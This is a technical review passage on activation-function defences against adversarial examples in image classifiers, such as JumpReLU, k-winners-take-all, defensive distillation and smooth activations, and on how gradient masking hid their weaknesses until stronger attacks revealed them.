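| WideResNet, adversarially trained | 6.4% → 44.4% | 4.8% → 6.1% |

The two attacks give fairly similar figures for the ReLU networks, but their figures for the JumpReLU networks differ by a factor of six or seven. A successful perturbation puts an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so the smaller trust-region figures are more accurate, and they show a modest gain at best. Erichson and colleagues acknowledge that the trust-region attack is stronger, but argue that changes of around 6% are visible to people and therefore less useful to an attacker, although the ReLU network already needed changes of 4.8%.

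The two-node network shows how DeepFool could go wrong. With κ = 0.45, only the first node is on at (0.6, 0.5), so the margin is 0.7 and its gradient is (2, −1). If the network stayed linear, moving by (−t, +t) would reduce the margin by 3t and reach the boundary at t ≈ 0.23. But the second node's sum passes the threshold at t ≈ 0.017, where the margin drops abruptly from 0.65 to 0.2. From there the margin follows the original formula, 0.3 − 6t, and reaches zero at t = 0.05, exactly where the boundary was under ReLU.

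DeepFool relies on this kind of linear approximation, so it would jump to t ≈ 0.23, find that the label had changed, and report a perturbation almost five times larger than necessary. FGSM would still work, because the gradient's signs are correct. The example shows that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens in real networks. The gap between DeepFool and the trust-region attack is what we would expect if it were common.

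DeepFool also explains some of the paper's most impressive grey-box results. It stops as soon as the label flips, so its examples lie just across the boundary, and a small shift in the boundary puts many of them back on the correct side. This is probably why the adversarially trained WideResNet's accuracy rose from 0% to 28.6% when Erichson and colleagues changed the activation after building the examples.

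### The missing attacks on JumpReLU

Erichson and colleagues did not run a query attack. PGD, DeepFool and the trust-region attack all follow gradients, and although the grey-box results are captioned as black-box attacks, the attacker had the original network's weights. A query attack would have been a useful check. In the two-node network, HopSkipJump could find the boundary at t = 0.05 regardless of the gradient at the starting point. Square Attack would also work there, since the margin falls all the way to the boundary.

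An appendix to the paper contains a stronger clue. Erichson and colleagues built PGD examples on networks with one value of κ and tried them on networks with another, this time using enough steps to fool the source network almost always. Examples from a network with a low κ also fooled networks with a higher one, but those from a network with a high κ did not fool networks with a lower one. ReLU is JumpReLU with κ = 0, so an attacker should try BPDA with JumpReLU in the forward pass and ReLU in the backward pass. Erichson and colleagues instead suggested that the defender use a large κ for the gradient and a smaller one for classification, a set-up they admit is somewhat pathological. It would not stop a white-box attacker, who can compute the gradient with any κ.

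They also tried drawing κ at random on each run, between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They acknowledge that this is meant to obfuscate the gradient, and that obfuscated gradients do not guarantee safety. The adversarially trained WideResNet's accuracy under PGD rose from 67.89% to 71.82%, and the trust-region attack now failed on 29% of images. But they do not report using EOT, so these gains are weak evidence of robustness.

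### A steeper slope at test time

Borji (2020), in *Harnessing adversarial examples with a surprisingly simple defense*, made an even simpler change. Borji trained networks with ordinary ReLU and then, at test time, replaced it with

f(z) = a · max(z, 0)

where a is a slope of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The networks were small. The MNIST one had about 98% accuracy on clean images, and the CIFAR-10 ones only about 60%.

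On MNIST, slopes of 2 and 5 recovered part of the accuracy lost to FGSM, and at slopes of 10 and 100 the attack had no effect. Steeper slopes also worked very well against PGD with 40 steps and two other variants of FGSM. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, though steeper slopes sometimes lowered clean accuracy. But they made no difference against DeepFool or StepLL, a single-step attack that aims for the class the network considers least likely, and they helped less against FGSM aimed at a chosen wrong label. When Borji ran 25 attacks from a public library, most of the improvement was against FGSM and related attacks, and one attack did much more damage than before.

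Borji first suggests that a steeper slope strengthens the features that matter most for the correct class. Borji then proposes, as a "perhaps, more plausible" explanation, that the gradients explode during the backward pass, but finds it strange that this does not stop targeted attacks. A short calculation points to a different problem with the gradient, one that explains why targeted attacks still work.

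### Why the labels don't change

In a ReLU network with L hidden layers and no bias terms, raising the slope of every ReLU from 1 to a multiplies every logit by a^L. The first layer's outputs become a times larger, because max(az, 0) = a · max(z, 0) for any positive a. The second layer's sums are then a times larger too, and that layer's steeper slope multiplies them by a again. Each later hidden layer adds another factor of a.

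Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the network gives every input, including every adversarial example, the same label as before. A decision-based attack therefore gets the same answers to its queries. An attack that compares logits is also unaffected, unless the factor changes randomly between queries.

The attacks that fail are those that use the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. With two classes, its gradient is

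∇L = p_B · ∇(z_B − z_A)

where z_A and z_B are the logits and p_B is the probability of the wrong class, B. At (0.6, 0.5) in the original two-node network, p_B is 0.43 and the gradient is about (−1.28, 1.28). With a = 1000, the logits become 700 and 400. The gap of 300 makes p_B about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. Programmers call this underflow. The whole gradient is now zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged, although the boundary is still at t = 0.05. Saturated ReLU networks fail to give a gradient for the same reason.

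The gradient is distorted well before it disappears. Once the gap passes about 17, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower the correct logit becomes zero. Borji's MNIST network uses the steeper slope in three layers, so slopes of 10 and 100 multiply its logits by roughly a thousand and a million. FGSM stopped working at those settings, as expected with logits that large.

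Targeted attacks avoid the problem because they use a different loss. To force label B, the attacker lowers −log p_B, whose gradient is p_A · ∇(z_A − z_B). When the network is very confident in A, p_A is close to 1 and the gradient is large. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding factors for any number of classes. Before the attack succeeds, the factor for an untargeted attack is the total probability of all the wrong classes, which underflows, while the factor for a targeted attack is the predicted class's probability minus the target's, which doesn't. StepLL is targeted and DeepFool usually works on the logits directly, so both should keep working, as Borji found.

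### What the biases change

Borji's networks have biases, so the exact argument fails for them. Working through the layers as before shows that the steeper network equals a^L times a network with smaller biases. The first layer's bias is unchanged, the second's is divided by a, the third's by a², and so on, up to the output layer's by a^L. A steep slope therefore almost removes every bias after the first layer.

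Changing the slope can move the boundary in either direction if the network has biases. Suppose class B's logit in the two-node network has an added bias of 0.2. The margin at (0.6, 0.5) is then 0.1, and the boundary lies at t ≈ 0.017. With a = 1000, the bias has almost no effect, so the boundary moves out to almost t = 0.05. Inputs of class A near this boundary gain some robustness, but inputs of class B on the other side lose it, and some now get the wrong label. The shift is not chosen to improve robustness. It also explains how a change of slope can lower clean accuracy, which would be impossible without biases.

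In a network without biases, raising the slope to a has exactly the same effect as multiplying the pixel values by a^L, whatever the signs of the weights. With biases, the two differ because enlarging the input also shrinks the relative effect of the first layer's bias. Borji mistakenly attributes the difference to negative weights.

A further test by Borji supports the masking explanation. Borji trained a second network to reproduce the defended network's logits and built FGSM and PGD examples on it. These examples severely reduced the defended network's accuracy, though less than direct attacks reduced the undefended network's, as one would expect of examples built on a copy. Borji left black-box attacks to future work and asked readers to treat the findings with scepticism.

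### Removing the scale from the loss

An attacker with the weights can undo the steeper slope by computing the gradient at slope 1, or by dividing the logits by a large constant before computing the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used the second method on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the network's gradient was zero and PGD had little success. Dividing the logits by up to 1,000 restored the gradient and showed that the network was much less robust than it had seemed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) also rescales the logits to attack a defence that gives some training images more weight than others.

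Croce and Hein wanted a loss that works without anyone having to guess the right constant. Their difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, is

−(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Multiplying every logit by the same number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. Croce and Hein included an attack with a targeted version of this loss in AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues instead keep the cross-entropy loss but divide the logits by the gap between the two highest, then multiply by a number chosen at each step to minimise rounding error. On the defence that Croce and Hein had rescaled, 100 steps of PGD with ordinary cross-entropy left 79.12% accuracy, and the same attack with the new loss left 40.12%. For most of the other CIFAR-10 networks they tested, the difference was only one to three points, so severe masking of this kind is the exception,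 and ruling it out takes little computation.

### Defensive distillation

An earlier and better-known defence enlarged the logits through training. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) train one network with its logits divided by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. They then train a second network of the same size on the first network's output probabilities, again dividing by T, and use this second network without the division.

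They reported that the success rate of the JSMA attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They took the shrinking of gradients, by factors of up to 10³⁰, as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a simpler cause. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. They measured an average logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the division is removed after training, the softmax outputs round to 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner restored the division while computing the gradient and made two small changes to JSMA. Their attack then forced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images, compared with 86% against an ordinary network.

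Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced the C&W attack, which works on the logits and succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the temperature had no effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example that the attack found. They also broke the defence by transferring adversarial examples from an ordinary network. When that network misclassified the examples with high enough confidence, all of them fooled the distilled network too.

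Distillation retrains the network, so it can move the decision boundary, whereas changing the slope in a network without biases cannot. Carlini and Wagner say distillation added almost no value, which slightly understates their own CIFAR-10 results, where the average Euclidean distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.33 to 0.60. They also couldn't explain why FGSM still failed after the logits were divided by T. Even so, their attack succeeded on every image, which contradicts most of the original claim that distillation protects the network.

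### Zero gradients in undefended ballot readers

Logits can become this large without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. They were studying an attack in which a dishonest printer adds faint marks to empty bubbles so that a machine counts them as votes. The task is easy, and the networks became extremely confident. On the first step of PGD, a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles gave a gradient of exactly zero for all 1,000 test images.

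They traced this to rounding by working through the last layer by hand for two similar-looking marks. The gradient was zero for the mark with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, but nonzero for the other, which had a gap of 36.6. The problem occurs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the reduced-precision arithmetic that graphics processors use by default can make it worse.

DLR needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator, the difference between the two logits. Without the denominator, the loss is no longer protected against rescaling, but it involves no exponentials and its gradient did not vanish. The table shows the ResNet-20's accuracy under the same version of PGD with each loss.

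| Training images | Budget | Cross-entropy | Difference of logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | 8/255 | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Clear bubbles only | 255/255 | 100% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles and borderline marks | 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles and borderline marks | 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, the first network appeared robust even when the attacker could replace the whole image, and the second appeared to become more robust as the budget grew. Both results are warning signs of masking, and both disappeared with the new loss. Even with the new loss, the network trained on clear bubbles classified every image correctly at 8/255, so its robustness to small changes may well be real. However, it is of little use for counting votes, because it was only about 79% accurate when the test included borderline marks.

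## k-winners-take-all activations

Most of the designers described so far wanted their activations to absorb an attacker's changes, and masked the gradient as a side effect. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) masked it deliberately in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They accepted that an accurate network will probably always have adversarial examples, and tried to make those examples hard to find. Their activation function makes the network's output jump at many points as the input changes, so the gradient at one input is a poor guide to the output at nearby inputs. They did not test the defence against query attacks. The next year, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defended networks' accuracy almost to zero with an attack based on the same idea as query attacks.

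### Keeping only the largest outputs

Whether a ReLU node is on depends only on its own sum. Under k-winners-take-all, or k-WTA, it depends on every other node in the layer. For a layer with sums y₁, …, y_N, the output of node j is

φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest sums in the layer, and 0 otherwise

In a layer of N nodes, k is γN rounded down, where the fraction γ, called the sparsity ratio, is the same for every layer. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 1,000 nodes passes on its 100 largest sums. A convolutional layer selects the k largest sums across all channels and positions together, because Xiao and colleagues found that this worked best. Finding the k largest of N numbers takes time proportional to N, as does applying ReLU, so the change adds little computation.

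A k-WTA network is linear while its set of winners stays the same, just as a ReLU network is linear while the same nodes stay on. The two differ at the borders between these linear regions. A ReLU node switches off when its sum reaches zero, so its output doesn't jump. A k-WTA node switches off when another node's sum exceeds its own. At that point both nodes have the same sum, x*, which may be well above zero. If a node in the next layer gives the outgoing node weight w_out and the incoming one weight w_in, its sum jumps by (w_in − w_out)x*. A smaller k makes x* larger, and so makes the jumps larger.

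In the two-node network with k = 1, only the first node wins at (0.6, 0.5), so the margin and its gradient are the same as in the JumpReLU example. An attacker who moves the input by (−t, +t) and extrapolates from that gradient would again expect the boundary at t ≈ 0.23. But at t = 0.05 both sums equal 0.55, and the second node takes over, so the margin jumps from 0.55 to −0.55. The label flips at the same point as under ReLU, although the attacker could not have predicted the jump from the gradient. The gradient's signs are still right here, but they are much less reliable in a deep network, where each jump changes which nodes win in all the later layers.

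### Why the jumps don't stop training

Xiao and colleagues prove that the jumps are dense, meaning that an attacker can't go far without crossing one. Their theorem covers a single layer with m inputs, l nodes, random Gaussian weights and no biases. Multiplying an input x by a positive number does not change which sums are largest, so the theorem measures only the part of a change that is perpendicular to x. Call the length of that part d. If

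l ≥ C · (m/γβ) · log(m/γβ)

for a large enough constant C, then with high probability every input with d²/‖x‖² ≥ β has a different set of winners from x. In words, the wider the layer, the smaller the change that is certain to alter the set of winners.

The theorem requires much wider layers than anyone uses. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and changing each by 0.031 gives a β of roughly 0.003 for a typical image. With γ = 0.1, the layer would need more than 100 million nodes even if C were 1, while the first layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 65,536. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss around test images. The surface was smooth for ReLU networks and full of spikes for k-WTA networks.

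Such a surface ought to make training hard too, since training also follows a gradient, though with respect to the weights instead of the input. A second theorem addresses this. It says that if a layer is wide enough and no two training inputs point in the same direction, then with high probability no two of them share a single winning node:

A(Wxᵢ) ∩ A(Wxⱼ) = ∅ for all i ≠ j

where A is the set of winners and W the weight matrix. Training could then adjust the weights for each input without disturbing the others. However, the formal version holds k fixed while the layer grows, whereas the defence makes k a fixed share of the layer. With γ = 0.1, each input uses a tenth of the nodes, so at most ten inputs can have entirely separate winners, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the sets overlap.

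Their informal explanation is more convincing. A small change to the weights alters the winners, and so makes the loss jump, for only a few training images. The training loss adds up the losses on many images, so these jumps barely affect the total. An attacker works on one image at a time, so the jumps are not smoothed out. In their plots, the training loss changed smoothly with the weights. Training became slow at low sparsity ratios, so for γ = 0.1 without adversarial training they started at 0.2 and lowered the ratio by 0.005 every two passes through the data.

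### The case against BPDA

Xiao and colleagues knew that BPDA had broken earlier defences that masked their gradients, and gave two reasons why it would not break theirs. First, they knew of no smooth function close enough to k-WTA to replace it in the backward pass. Second, even if one existed, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would build up until the gradient was useless. Thermometer encoding, by contrast, has only one such step, at the input.

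The first reason shows only that nobody had yet found a replacement. The second is plausible but not a proof. Such errors need not make an attack fail, since the final attack on stochastic activation pruning worked even though it ignored the deletions in every layer of the backward pass. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence without using two related ideas, which they leave as exercises for the reader. One is to look for a smooth approximation of k-WTA, and the other is to build adversarial examples on a less sparse network, whose outputs fluctuate less, and transfer them to the sparser one.

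### The original results

The main tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm perturbation budget of 0.031. The table gives the accuracy for γ = 0.1, which gave the best worst-case results. The transfer attack used PGD examples generated on VGG19.

| Training and activation | Clean | PGD | PGD with momentum | C&W | DeepFool | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.9% |
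| Ordinary, k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.3% | 13.1% | 27.9% | 55.6% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial, ReLU | 83.5% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 46.8% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial, k-WTA | 78.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% | 64.4% | 70.4% | 73.4% |

Under the most damaging attack on each network, k-WTA raised accuracy from 0% to 13.1% with ordinary training and from 43.6% to 50.7% with adversarial training. It lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points. Robustness also improved with two other network designs, two other forms of adversarial training and two other datasets. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, a k-WTA network without adversarial training had 62.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for a ReLU network.

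Some of these figures look odd. C&W was the strongest attack against the adversarially trained ReLU network, but against the k-WTA version, accuracy was 14 points higher under C&W than under PGD with momentum. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, C&W and DeepFool minimise the Euclidean size of the change, so they should do much worse than PGD under a max-norm budget, yet the results are often within a few points. That suggests the PGD runs were weak. PGD had only 40 steps and the version with momentum had 20, and neither was repeated from different starting points. The paper also didn't plot accuracy against the size of the budget, which might have revealed the masking.

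### Transfer attacks as the only black-box test

Xiao and colleagues gave several reasons for testing only transfer attacks. They expected black-box attacks to be weaker than white-box ones because the attacker has less information. They considered query attacks such as the Boundary Attack less effective than gradient attacks, and considered transfer from an independently trained copy of the target the strongest black-box attack. They also knew that a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one is a sign of masking, and reported that they had not seen this.

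They had looked for that sign with a transfer attack, which was unlikely to show it. Two copies of the same architecture can differ a great deal inside if they are trained from different random starting weights. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't normally disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. A decision-based attack, by contrast, can match a gradient attack if it runs until it stops improving.

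Results in the paper's appendix are also evidence against treating an independent copy as the strongest test. With ordinary training, examples built on one k-WTA network left another with 71.2% accuracy, while examples built on a ReLU network left the k-WTA network with 61.2%. Examples built on one ReLU network left another with 4.8%. Xiao and colleagues took the poor transfer between k-WTA networks as a strength, but it would also be expected if PGD on a k-WTA network mostly finds examples that depend on that network's particular jumps, which another copy doesn't share. Mahmood and colleagues call the original transfer test weak, and their own later attack, which used a substitute trained on queried labels, fooled k-WTA more often than ReLU.

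### How Tramèr and colleagues broke it

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released ResNet-18 networks with γ = 0.1, one trained normally and one adversarially, using perturbations of up to 8/255. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 to check whether the original attack had stopped too early. The loss swung up and down instead of continuing to rise, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They suspected that these swings might create adversarial examples at inputs that an ordinary network would classify correctly with high confidence.

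Next they plotted the margin along a random direction from a clean image, changing the input by at most 0.1%. Even over this tiny range, the margin repeatedly stayed nearly constant and then jumped to a new level. The gradient is undefined only at the jumps. Everywhere else, software computes the correct slope of the current plateau, but a PGD step moves the input across many plateaus, where that slope no longer applies.

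They therefore needed the trend over a wider area. They hypothesised that a strong black-box attack would work if it queried the network and estimated slopes by finite differences over a larger region, so that the small jumps averaged out. The paper gives the final attack as PGD with this estimate in place of the gradient:

g(x) = (2/σM) Σ [∇ₓL(f(x + δ), y) + ∇ₓL(f(x − δ), y)]

Each δ is a random Gaussian perturbation with standard deviation σ = 8/255, equal to the budget. The attack took 100 steps and used M = 20,000 perturbations per step, in pairs of opposite sign, for a total of two million perturbed copies of each image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training.

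### What the printed formula computes

As printed, the formula averages the gradients of the loss at points near x. Computing those gradients requires the weights, so the attack is white-box. The idea, however, came from black-box estimation, which uses only loss values.

Averaged gradients and finite differences give the same answer for a smooth function, but they can disagree for a function with jumps because only finite differences include the jumps. Suppose that moving the input in some direction takes it across plateaus 0.001 wide, and that the margin rises by 0.002 along each plateau and drops by 0.005 at each edge. The gradient is +2 on every plateau, so its average is +2 however many points the attacker samples, and the attacker moves the input the wrong way. Two queries 0.01 apart would give a slope of −3, because the margin falls by 0.03 between them.

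The formula may be a misprint. Dividing by σ serves no purpose in an average of gradients, but it belongs in the NES estimate, which multiplies each perturbation by a difference in scores. Yao, Bielik and colleagues call the attack NES in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, also describes it as querying the model and taking finite differences, without the white-box gradient. If that is what Tramèr and colleagues ran, the scores alone were enough to break the defence, using about two million queries per image. If they averaged gradients, the slopes on the plateaus must have followed the wider trend well enough for the average to be useful. The accuracy figures hold either way, but the attack is black-box only if it used scores alone.

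### The harm to adversarial training

In the original tests, adversarial training with ReLU gave a worst-case accuracy of 43.6%. With k-WTA, the same training gave 0.16% under the stronger attack, so the new activation had removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

Adversarial training failed to make the k-WTA network robust because the attack that supplied the training examples was weak. Xiao and colleagues ran eight steps of PGD on the k-WTA network itself, so the network's discontinuities hindered the training attack just as they hindered the test attack. PGD rarely found perturbations close to the worst ones, and the network learned to classify the weaker ones it was given. Training therefore did little to move the decision boundary away from the most dangerous perturbations. Training only on FGSM examples at a large budget fails against PGD in the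 same way.

The usual measurements would not reveal this, because the network does well on both the training and test examples when the same kind of attack produces them. Training with the stronger attack would avoid the problem, but if each step needs 20,000 perturbed copies, eight steps need 160,000 for every image on every pass through the data. A designer could look for a way around the jumps that takes less computation, but an attacker could then use it too.

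### AutoAttack and automated search

Croce and Hein included an adversarially trained k-WTA network in their first large test of AutoAttack. The network's accuracy on clean images was 79.28%, and the perturbation budget was 0.031. FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, uses gradients to look for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's prediction.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
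| PGD variant with cross-entropy loss | 39.99% |
| PGD variant with targeted DLR loss | 32.34% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |

FAB did not fool the network on any image, and Square Attack left accuracy 12 points lower than the best gradient attack did. Xiao and colleagues had looked for this warning sign, a black-box attack outperforming gradient attacks, and had not found it. Of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested under the max norm in their main comparison, this was the only one where Square Attack did best. The plateaus are tiny compared with the budget, and each square in Square Attack changes pixels by as much as the budget allows, so the attack crosses many jumps at once and uses only the resulting output.

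Even so, 18.50% is far above the 0.16% that the tailored attack left. Part of the difference may come from the use of different networks. Croce and Hein compare their result with a published figure of 52.4%, which matches the one Xiao and colleagues gave for a DenseNet-121. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18.

Yao and colleagues wrote a program that searches through combinations of known attacks, loss functions and changes to the network for the ones that work best against a given defence. On what they describe as the network that Tramèr and colleagues had broken, AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, left 5.40% accuracy at 8/255. They removed NES from the search to see whether the program could find another effective attack, and it found a combination that left 2.31%. AutoAttack would therefore have been enough to refute the original claim, but not to show that almost no robustness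 remained.

At half the budget, 4/255, the outcome depended heavily on computing time. AutoAttack left an adversarially trained k-WTA network with 64.91% accuracy, and the program's first attack left it with 63.56%. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack 30 seconds per image instead of at most three, accuracy fell to 17.70%. That attack took 38 hours, compared with less than two for the first. The first two results agreed closely, and on their own they would have been good reason to think the network was robust at that budget.

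### Catching a weak attack before trusting it

The swinging loss can also make PGD lose an adversarial example it has already found. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in the four most popular Python attack libraries returned the last point the attack reached, even if only an earlier point had fooled the network. This rarely matters on a smooth loss, because PGD tends to stay on the wrong side of the boundary once it has crossed, but on a k-WTA network the next step can easily undo a success. Xiao and colleagues used Foolbox, one of the four libraries, so the fault may have inflated their robustness figures if their version had it.

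The SecML-Torch tutorial attacks an adversarially trained k-WTA network on five images. PGD from Foolbox fooled the network on none of them. A version with the same settings that kept the best point succeeded on two, and one that also averaged over 300 nearby samples per step succeeded on four. Five images are too few to estimate accuracy, but they show that returning the wrong point can hide adversarial examples the attack has already found.

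Pintor and colleagues also propose a quick check for this kind of surface before running an attack. The tester draws 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of the image and compares the loss at each point with the loss at the image. If the losses differ by 10% or more on average, the gradient is probably unreliable, and Pintor and colleagues recommend averaging it over random perturbations.

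Another way to check an attack is to run it on a network known to have adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, keep all of the defended network except its last layer. They sample some points close to a clean image and others at the edge of the budget, then train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. Every point in the second group is then an adversarial example. If the designer's attack can't find an adversarial example in this network, its failure against the original defence is no evidence that the defence is robust. They also try random guessing with about as many queries, to make sure the planted examples aren't too easy to find. They applied the test to thirteen published defences, including k-WTA, and the original attacks failed it for eleven.

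This test suits k-WTA well because it keeps the activations that can make attacks fail. It also works for any kind of attack, including query and transfer attacks. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since an attack might find the planted examples and still miss those in the original network.

### Random winners in small groups

Researchers have since returned to winner-take-all activations with local winner-take-all (LWTA), in which nodes compete within small groups instead of across the whole layer. Xiao and colleagues had earlier tried a deterministic version. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, it reached a worst-case accuracy of 46.6%, four points below k-WTA under the same weak attacks, and clean accuracy fell to 71.4%.

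In *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021) draw the winner of each group at random, with probabilities the network learns, and add adversarial training with PGD. They tested the networks against gradient-based white-box attacks and black-box attacks, and report state-of-the-art robustness with very high accuracy on clean images.

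The design combines the random deletions of stochastic activation pruning with the competition between nodes that made k-WTA's gradients useless, and both could mask its gradients. An attack would have to average over the random winners and over a wide enough area around the image, and a query attack would have to repeat its queries. The adversarial training also needs checking, because it protects the network only if PGD could find strong adversarial examples while the winners kept changing.

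## Smooth activations combined with adversarial training

The jumps in k-winners-take-all hindered adversarial training as much as they hindered attackers, because both rely on the network's gradients. Other researchers have instead replaced ReLU with a smooth function to make the gradients more informative, so that adversarial training can find stronger examples to learn from. Attackers get better gradients too, so if such a network withstands an attack, gradient masking is less likely to be the reason.

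### The kink in ReLU

ReLU's slope is 0 for negative sums and 1 for positive ones, with a sudden jump at zero. When a step of PGD switches nodes on or off, the gradient can change abruptly, and the one computed before the step may be a poor guide to where the step leads. Three common replacements bend gradually instead:

Softplus: (1/α) · ln(1 + e^(αz))
Swish: z / (1 + e^(−αz))
GELU: z · Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. All three functions are close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large and positive. A larger α gives a sharper bend, closer to ReLU's. With α = 10, the slope of Softplus rises from 0.27 at z = −0.1 to 0.73 at z = 0.1.

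At (−1, −1) in the two-node network, both ReLU nodes are off, so the gradient is zero. With Softplus and α = 1, each node has a slope of 0.27 there, and the margin's gradient is about (0.81, −0.81). With α = 10, the gradient shrinks to about (0.00014, −0.00014), but its signs are the same as where both nodes are on, and FGSM and PGD need only the signs.

### Smooth adversarial training

In 2020, Xie and colleagues proposed smooth adversarial training, which replaces ReLU with smooth activation functions. Adversarial training uses gradients first to build the adversarial example and then to update the weights, and they argued that the sudden change in ReLU's gradient at zero harms both steps. On ImageNet, their method raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points, with no extra computation.

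That is a large gain, but it came from training with a single-step attack, as Singla and colleagues point out in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. Changes in the gradient along the way weaken this kind of attack most. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, then tested them with 20 steps from five starting points. At the best point in training, accuracy under attack was 51.06% with ReLU, 50.15% with GELU and 49.41% with Swish. The dataset and network also differed from those of Xie and colleagues, but the extra attack steps may well have provided much of the benefit that smoothness provided on ImageNet.

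Smooth functions did reduce overfitting. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked training images often keeps rising after accuracy on attacked test images has started to fall. After 200 passes through the data, the ReLU network had 82% accuracy on attacked training images and 49% on attacked test images. Swish had 56% and 49%, so the gap was smaller because the network did worse on the training images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Swish did better at the end of training, with 24.3% compared with 18.8% for ReLU. But stopping ReLU's training early gave 25.9%, about the same as the best result for Swish.

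Singla and colleagues attribute the effect to low curvature rather than smoothness. They also tested leaky ReLU, which has a kink but keeps a positive slope for negative inputs. This kind of overfitting also disappeared with leaky ReLU when its two slopes were close enough.

### The maximum second derivative

The second derivative of an activation function, σ″(z), measures how fast its slope changes. Its maximum value is 0.5 for Swish with α = 1, 0.8 for GELU, and effectively infinite for ReLU, because ReLU's slope jumps. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) tested a much wider range of maximum values in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*.

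They used a family of three functions with an adjustable parameter α. The first is Softplus. Multiplying its derivative by z gives the second, Swish, and multiplying the derivative of Swish by z gives the third. The second derivative of each function peaks at z = 0, with values of α/4, α/2 and α respectively. A maximum of 7 therefore means α = 28 for Softplus, 14 for Swish and 7 for the third function. *RCR-AF*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), had presented the Softplus member as a new activation a year earlier. Its formula simplifies to Softplus with a limit on z.

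In the main experiment, Yu, Su and Zhu trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with every integer α from 1 to 50. They used DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with extra data augmentation, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. The three functions gave different curves when robust accuracy was plotted against α, but when it was plotted against the maximum second derivative, the curves nearly overlapped below 15 and all peaked between 4 and 10. The best range was the same for a larger WideResNet-28-10, for two other methods of adversarial training and for CIFAR-100.

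With the maximum set to 7, the three functions reached 54.57%, 54.79% and 54.49%, compared with 51.69% for GELU and 51.37% for ReLU. The adjusted Swish, the best of the three, also had higher clean accuracy than ReLU (87.24% against 85.23%).

These tests included one black-box attack, Square Attack, as part of AutoAttack. But the results give only the combined accuracy, so readers can't check whether Square Attack did better than the gradient attacks, which would be a sign of gradient masking. The tests included no transfer or decision-based attacks. Masking seems unlikely for functions this smooth, but HopSkipJump would have been an easy extra check.

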